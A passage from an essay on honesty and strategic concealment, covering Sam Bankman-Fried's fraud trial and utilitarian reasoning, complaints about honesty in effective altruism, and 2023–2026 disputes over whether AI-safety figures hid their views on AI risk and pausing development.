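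A confession is usually persuasive because it harms the speaker, and this one did harm him. But he may also have found it more comfortable to appear as a cynic who saw ethics as a game than as someone who had tried to be moral and failed. Some Forum users wondered whether he was damaging his own reputation to protect EA. Prosecutors later produced a list of ways to repair his image, which he had written after the collapse and labelled as probably bad ideas. It included coming out as a Republican and attacking "the woke agenda". Given that list, his line about woke westerners looks less like a moment of candour.

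At the trial, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Mark Cohen, called the messages "off-the-cuff musings about past events". The prosecutor, Danielle Sassoon, replied that Bankman-Fried had thought he was speaking privately to someone he trusted, which made it more likely that he was telling the truth. Judge Lewis Kaplan let the jury see the messages. Sassoon's argument is reasonable if he did believe that, though he had spent years dealing with reporters.

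### The trial and the appeals

Better evidence came from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and was Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend. She testified in October 2023 that he called himself a utilitarian and thought attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work. She said the only moral rule that mattered to him was to do whatever would produce the most utility. She also recalled him saying he would flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other side would make it more than twice as good. Working with him, she said, made her more willing to lie and steal. At his direction, she had prepared seven alternative balance sheets for a lender, and he picked one that hid how much Alameda had borrowed from FTX.

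Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame Bankman-Fried's philosophy. But the coin flip she described is nearly the same bet that he had accepted on Cowen's podcast, before he or Ellison was in trouble. Her testimony is strong evidence that he privately rejected side constraints, but much weaker evidence that he took the money to do good. By her account, much of it went to repay lenders who wanted their loans back, which kept Alameda in business.

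The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023. In March 2024 Judge Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, finding that he had also lied on the witness stand. Kaplan denied him a new trial in April 2026, saying the request "appears to be one part of a plan to rescue his reputation", as Konnath (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried Loses Bid For New Trial In FTX Case*. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, days after Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). He appealed to the Supreme Court in September, according to a CNN report cited in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026).

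AP (2026) reported that the appeals court held the evidence proved Bankman-Fried had reassured customers while moving billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying records to hide it. This refutes his claim to Piper that each decision had seemed fine. It doesn't settle his motive, which the jury did not have to decide.

### Why it was not a noble lie

Even if Barrish's reading is correct, the case does badly on the four questions drawn from Plato. Bankman-Fried knowingly lied about customers' money and, on this reading, about his own principles.

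Bankman-Fried had no authority of the kind Plato describes. Customers had asked him to look after their money, but not to decide what they should believe about it. He also lacked the knowledge that is supposed to excuse a ruler's lies. He told Piper that FTX had lost track of about $8 billion that customers had sent to Alameda. Unless that was also false, he was estimating consequences for the whole world without knowing where his customers' deposits were.

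The people Bankman-Fried deceived carried the risk, while any benefit was meant for others, such as the poor or future generations. But Easton found that $16.4 million of investors' money had bought a Bahamian property for Bankman-Fried's parents. The bankruptcy managers later arranged to pay most customers more than their accounts had been worth when FTX failed, though many missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices. Kaplan was unmoved by the repayment plan at sentencing and compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins.

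The lie about his principles comes closer to a noble lie. He might have thought that young effective altruists would do terrible damage if they broke rules based on their own estimates, and that they were better off hearing that nobody should. That would be Sidgwick's esoteric morality, with Bankman-Fried as the exception. But he also won the trust of customers, donors and politicians by talking this way, so he should not have been the one to judge whether the exception was justified.

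Both lies depended on secrecy. Customers would have withdrawn their deposits if they had known where the money was, and in November 2022 they tried to. All of Bankman-Fried's lies also used up the same trust, so lies that each seem worthwhile can together do more harm than good.

### Older complaints about honesty in EA

Bankman-Fried committed the fraud with only a few colleagues, but it revived an older suspicion that EA's way of thinking leads its members to treat honesty as one consideration among others. The mathematician and blogger Sarah Constantin made this charge in January 2017, in a post called *EA Has a Lying Problem*. She objected to remarks by people at prominent EA organisations. One remark was about the downsides of criticising such organisations in public, and another suggested that the pledge to give away 10% of one's income need not be treated as a strict promise. She also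 accused Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, of overstating weak evidence.

Defenders replied that comments in Facebook threads are poor evidence about a whole movement. That objection is fair, and only the last of these examples comes close to a false statement. Discouraging criticism is closer to withholding information, and taking a loose view of a pledge is a matter of keeping promises. Still, the complaint deserves more attention in EA than it would in most charities. Donors follow the advice of charity evaluators because they cannot check the evidence themselves, so they cannot rely on an evaluator that slants its findings for a good cause.

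Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, made a broader argument in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of "doing good"* (2023). She claims that the movement presents "doing good" to outsiders as giving to proven charities that help the world's poorest people, while insiders use the phrase to mean preventing human extinction, above all by artificial intelligence. She argues that the movement's organisations lead promising recruits from the first meaning to the second. She draws on the movement's own strategy papers and forum discussions, in which members consider which ideas to present to newcomers first.

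However, much of the second meaning was public. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had for years put AI at or near the top of its website's list of problems, and MacAskill published a popular book about the long-term future in 2022. When the Centre for Effective Altruism published a new introductory handbook in 2018, readers complained that it covered AI too much and poverty too little. Global health also received the largest share of the movement's money in the years before FTX collapsed. When members of a movement disagree about priorities, different people will get different impressions of it without anyone planning it.

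Gleiberman's argument about recruitment is stronger. An organiser who talks about malaria nets because they are easy to understand, while hoping that the listener will end up working on AI, practises selective emphasis. Whether this is objectionable depends on what he says when the listener asks what he thinks matters most, and on where the money goes. A donor who gives to "effective altruism" to fight malaria has a fair complaint if the gift pays for something else.

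### What EA leaders said after FTX

MacAskill responded on 11 November 2022, before the Piper messages. He wrote that EA had emphasised honesty and common-sense moral constraints for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds, he must have thought himself above those constraints. Fox News quoted MacAskill as saying he would be ashamed if the goodwill attached to EA had "laundered fraud". On 10 November, the AI-safety researcher Evan Hubinger had written on the Forum that fraud in the service of effective altruism was unacceptable, and that people who judge acts by their consequences should firmly commit themselves against it.

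MacAskill was right about the record, as the Centre for Effective Altruism had listed integrity among its guiding principles since 2017, on the grounds that trust and accurate information are essential to doing good. But this is an argument for honesty based on its results, and according to Ellison, Bankman-Fried thought such arguments failed. Williams's objection to valuing honesty as a means applies here.

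MacAskill had also helped build Bankman-Fried's reputation. Before the collapse, he praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla, which he took as an honest sign that Bankman-Fried meant to give his money away. He later wrote that he had believed what he said and hated having misjudged the man. If he did believe it, he resembles Plato's later rulers, who pass on a false story in good faith. But *Time* reported in March 2023 that former colleagues from Alameda had warned EA leaders, including MacAskill, about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before. Those warnings were about his character and management and did not reveal the later theft, but they were a reason to praise him less.

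Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired a law firm to investigate its ties to FTX. It announced that the lawyers had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. It did not publish their full report, so outsiders have had to rely on its account of the findings.

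## Have people worried about AI said what they believe?

A year after FTX collapsed, people who worry about AI were accusing one another of dishonesty. In October 2023, Leahy and Alfour (2023) said in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that many of their colleagues were lying to the public about whether AI development should continue. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who had founded the London AI company Conjecture, wanted a halt to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

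They said they kept meeting people who privately agreed that a halt would be best but thought it politically impossible. These people backed weaker measures in public because they feared losing influence over feasible measures if they demanded something extreme. They wanted to stay inside the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice publicly without being dismissed as extreme.

The main example was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI developer's published plan tying further development to safety measures at set levels of capability. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, promoted RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour wrote that AI companies were using these policies to make continued development look safe. When the two argued for a halt, people told them that most of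 the AI-safety community disagreed. They called Christiano's silence the "loudest".

### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

Leahy and Alfour defined lying to include hiding a belief in a way that predictably leaves others with a false one. By that standard, withholding information or emphasizing it selectively can be lying. Daniel Filan, an AI-safety researcher, replied that the definition is too broad. If he doesn't mention that he takes an iron supplement every week, people will assume he doesn't, but he hasn't lied to them. A reader on the EA Forum, where the essay also appeared, added that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and would be dishonest only if she misled people about wanting $20.

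Politicians rely on AI researchers to tell them how dangerous AI is, while nobody relies on Filan for information about his diet. Silence about the danger is therefore more serious than silence about iron tablets, but it is still not the same as saying something false.

Christiano answered that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

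An advertisement by opponents of RSPs supports him. That month the campaign group ControlAI sent a truck around Parliament Square in London, showing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, described the truck in the comments under Leahy and Alfour's essay. ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, whom the group's website had only just begun to name, also worked at Conjecture. So a colleague of Leahy and Alfour was publicising Christiano's open statements about the danger while they accused him of silence.

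Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who was friendly with many of the accused, doubted that they held the belief Leahy and Alfour had described, that all AGI progress should already have stopped and that otherwise there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Greenblatt put the chance of doom at about 35%, but thought that well-made RSPs could bring it below 5% if a regulator required them, partly by forcing a stop when one was needed. Someone with those estimates can be very frightened and still sincerely prefer RSPs. He also thought that a pause in training larger models might achieve little if chip-makers kept working, so "we should pause" could mean several different policies. He was not convinced that everyone had a duty to volunteer such views, or that staying silent should count as lying.

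Joe Collman, who mostly agreed with the essay, asked why anyone expected an RSP to trigger a pause, since a company could always say that stopping alone would not help. His doubt looks more justified now, because Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Greenblatt was talking about rules that a regulator enforces, so this doesn't refute him, and even if he was too optimistic, he was not lying.

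Evan Hubinger, who had condemned committing fraud for the greater good when FTX collapsed and now worked at Anthropic, came closest to saying what Leahy and Alfour wanted to hear. He wrote that he would "absolutely press" a button that would stop all AGI progress for 50 years. But he opposed asking governments for a general pause. He compared it to pressing climate scientists to call for an end to economic growth. He thought that had hurt their cause, even though halving consumption would probably solve the problem. His answer shows that a person could endorse RSPs and still say openly that stopping would be better.

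Christiano, Greenblatt and Hubinger therefore disagreed honestly with their accusers about policy. ARC's phrase "pragmatic middle ground" is easier to criticise. Collman noted that it makes a pause sound unreasonable without giving any argument against one, which is selective emphasis. Leahy and Alfour did not name most of the people they had in mind. If some of those people privately wanted all AGI work to stop and praised RSPs without saying so, they too practised selective emphasis. They would have lied only if they denied wanting it to stop.

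The essay also called this behaviour "lying for personal gain", because the people doing it gained influence. Collman objected that someone who seeks influence in order to save the world is not seeking personal gain in the usual sense. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that such a person still holds the influence herself and will use it to promote her own idea of what is good. Vaniver's point resembles Sidgwick's warning about professions that relax moral rules for themselves, since she can easily mistake what helps her career for what helps the world.

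### Jason Matheny's answer to the Senate

Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people working on AI policy while evaluating a grant, said that many of them argued for regulation by warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. They believed this, but he guessed that most of them worried more about AI taking over, which they mentioned less because officials would find it harder to take seriously. Tyre did not call this lying, but he thought it would become a lie if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they made the risk sound smaller than they believed it was. He suspected that many would do so, but admitted that he had no specific evidence.

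Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the discussion site where this exchange took place, offered Jason Matheny's Senate testimony as a test case. Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, had appeared before a committee earlier in 2023. Senator Gary Peters ended the hearing by asking the witnesses about catastrophic predictions for AGI. Matheny said, "I don't know", and called it a really difficult question. He then recommended measures he thought would be useful whether AGI was near or far, such as outside tests and audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. Habryka thought this answer misrepresented what Matheny believed and was a lie by Tyre's standard, although he was unsure whether to accept that standard.

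Arthur Conmy, another researcher, watched the recording and noticed that Peters had finished by asking how fast AI was moving, so Matheny may have been expressing uncertainty about dates. Ben Pace, who works with Habryka, replied that Peters had used the word "apocalyptic", and that the two witnesses who answered before Matheny had played down such risks. Pace concluded that Matheny had avoided the question, and called this "hiding" rather than "lying". Conmy then agreed that Matheny seemed to have deliberately left the risk out.

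Pace's description fits best. Almost anyone could truthfully say "I don't know" about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Habryka was inferring Matheny's private opinion from his general impression of him. But Matheny could have been franker without losing much. Tyre suggested Matheny could have said that forecasting was hard but that, after following the subject for years, he found the catastrophic concerns credible. The two other witnesses had just reassured the senators, so Matheny's silence left the senators with less reason to worry than they might otherwise have had.

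### Poisoning the well

The people Tyre interviewed had a practical reason for caution, which they called poisoning the well. Suppose some enthusiastic newcomers meet with congressional staff and propose a licensing scheme for AI without knowing how Congress works or which ideas could pass. The staff politely write them off as fools. Six months later, an experienced think tank proposes much the same scheme, and the staff remember who suggested it last time. Tyre thought this effect was real, but also that fear of it led established groups to press newcomers to keep their more alarming beliefs to themselves. He thought the Overton window was less likely to move if everyone tried to stay inside it.

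The forum user tlevin, in *tlevin's shortform*, made a broader case for modest demands. He thought AI-safety people relied too heavily on the idea that radical proposals shift the Overton window, and forgot that such proposals can also make their allies look unreasonable. He wrote that effective political groups in Washington more often look for small wins that do some good and reduce what they still need to ask for. He said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side. His argument justifies asking for less than one wants, which is compatible with full honesty, but it only weakly supports hiding how large one thinks the danger is.

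### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, after someone on LessWrong praised the AI safety community's integrity, Habryka made a harsher claim about the community as a whole. He thought outsiders were more likely to meet someone working hard to mislead them in AI safety than in political parties, religions or typical startups. He ranked only AI companies and the US military as worse. He argued that members of parties, religions and startups may say false things more often, but they rarely make extensive plans to change what other people believe.

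A commenter who had been in the community for ten years said he had never seen such planning. Habryka pointed to FTX and to Leverage Research, a secretive organisation with ties to EA. The commenter called both extreme cases, and Habryka agreed that he had not shown they were representative. The commenter's own employer tested its explanations of AI risk on volunteers to find out what confused them, but he said it had strict rules about accuracy. Habryka said that this was roughly the kind of planning he meant, and that most people drop the rules about accuracy. Habryka's ranking therefore measures effort and skill at persuasion as much as dishonesty. It may be a sensible guide to how wary an outsider should be, but it doesn't show that the community lies more than a political party does.

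In spring 2026, Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, accused effective altruists of playing "eleven-dimensional chess with the Overton window" when they should have been telling people what they thought. He blamed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and people around Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI-safety work. He said their policy was to play down their fears to build influence for later. He thought ordinary scientists would probably have done better because they know they are bad at political games.

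The blogger Scott Alexander answered that, apart from Bankman-Fried, he hadn't seen effective altruists lie much or even be particularly shy about their beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, had written that he put the chance of doom at 50%. He had also said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He had said that he would like another five to ten years before AGI, but that rival countries were building the same technology. Alexander concluded that Karnofsky and Amodei disagreed with MIRI about what to do but had not concealed their fears.

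Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and knows many of the people involved, thought Bensinger had badly misdescribed Open Philanthropy's former AI staff. They had spent years working through the dangers of superhuman AI in detail, and he had never felt any pressure from them to play down his own concerns. He also thought Amodei was sincere in putting the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 5%, though he considered that estimate indefensible.

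Bensinger apologised for seeming to criticise all of Open Philanthropy's staff, and called his original wording sloppy. He had also misread William MacAskill's short review of MIRI's book as showing that MacAskill was not very worried about AI. Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important" in the same text. Readers who are more worried than the writer can miss a fear the writer has stated plainly, which is a reason to be careful about accusing people of concealment.

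Bensinger did not withdraw his charge against Anthropic. Alexander had collected the company's most alarming statements, but Bensinger wanted to judge it by what it says on average, giving more weight to what it promotes most. Amodei gave his 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" when an interviewer asked for it on stage, and Anthropic had never put such a warning on its front page. Few people outside the field would understand that phrase to include most of humanity dying. Bensinger's complaint about selective emphasis is fair, because Anthropic publicises the benefits of its products far more than their dangers.

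Two of Bensinger's other examples come closer to lying. Amodei told lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although Bensinger says Amodei expects very powerful AI within a few years. If Amodei already expected that when he spoke, the description was misleading, but it was a lie only if he was describing when he expected the risks to arrive, rather than how hard they are to legislate for. Bensinger also accused Anthropic of lying when it presented its RSP as a binding commitment. The company's retreat in 2026 shows that outsiders should not have relied on the commitment, but a broken promise is a lie only if the people who made it did not intend to keep it.

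### Whether anyone can steer the Overton window

Understating a belief for strategic reasons makes sense only if the speaker can predict the effect. Davidmanheim (2026), in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, argued that hardly anyone can. To move public opinion indirectly, a speaker has to predict how allies, opponents and journalists will react to a statement, and then how others will react to those reactions. All of them may be trying to manipulate opinion too. People overrate their chances because they hear about the campaigns that seemed to work and forget those that vanished.

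His main example is "Defund the Police", a slogan from the 2020 American protests. Some supporters hoped that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look reasonable. Instead, Republicans associated every Democrat they could with it, and moderates spent two years disowning a position that most of them had never held. The example also counts against Leahy and Alfour, because many people who used the slogan meant it. Opponents still used it against milder reforms, as people who worry about poisoning the well would expect.

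Davidmanheim thought people in AI safety had made the mistake of understating their concerns. For years, he wrote, many effective altruists, including himself, said "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction. When the technology drew public interest almost overnight, the movement's public language was milder than its members' beliefs. He conceded that careful work had also earned the movement credibility, and that he distrusted hindsight accounts like his own. He advised people to usually say what they think is true, but accepted that those who meet policymakers sometimes have good reason to leave things out.

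The case for candour also depends on uncertain forecasts about how people will respond to each other's reactions. Leahy and Alfour predicted that if ARC and Open Philanthropy announced that AGI work should stop, employees and then company leaders would follow, and everyone could coordinate on a plan. But even if such a forecast fails, frank speakers have told people something true, whereas cautious speakers whose forecasts fail have misled people without any benefit.

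### Evidence that plain speech works

One prediction that bluntness would backfire has already been tested. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to a commenter under Leahy and Alfour's essay, a senior figure in AI governance called the letter stupid and said it would make later policy work much harder. Within eight months, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety. The letter may not have caused either event, but it didn't prevent them.

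ControlAI has since tried speaking frankly to lawmakers. By its own count, it briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and more than 100 had backed its campaign by that December. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have signed after a milder briefing, and those who agreed to meet may already have been sympathetic. Supporters also endorsed binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a halt. The campaign's success suggests that advocates can talk about extinction without ending a political conversation, at least when they then ask for something achievable. By contrast, Tyre had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to serious worries about an AI takeover.

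In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a better-controlled test. Across three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This answers the common objection that talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate harms. It does not show whether advisers who talk about extinction lose credibility with officials, which is what the cautious people in Washington fear.

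In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but judged current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported a surge of public attention. People had good reason to listen to Coxon, who had given up a job to speak. But AI had also become far more capable since 2023, and the same warning might have attracted much less notice then.

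### The calls to slow down in 2026

By mid-2026 many people inside AI companies were speaking openly. In July more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed that governments be able to block risky training and suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, so his position falls well short of what Leahy and Alfour wanted people to say.

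The people who signed these statements may have been honest about their views all along. Christiano had said in 2023 that he expected slowing down to require clearer evidence of danger, and someone who honestly held that position could support a slowdown once the evidence arrived. Speaking out also became safer as more colleagues did it. A researcher who wanted all AGI work to stop in 2023 but kept quiet for fear of losing influence could have signed the July letter, and so could one who trusted RSPs until she saw AI doing much of her laboratory's research. Only what they wrote or told colleagues in 2023 could show which of them had been hiding something.
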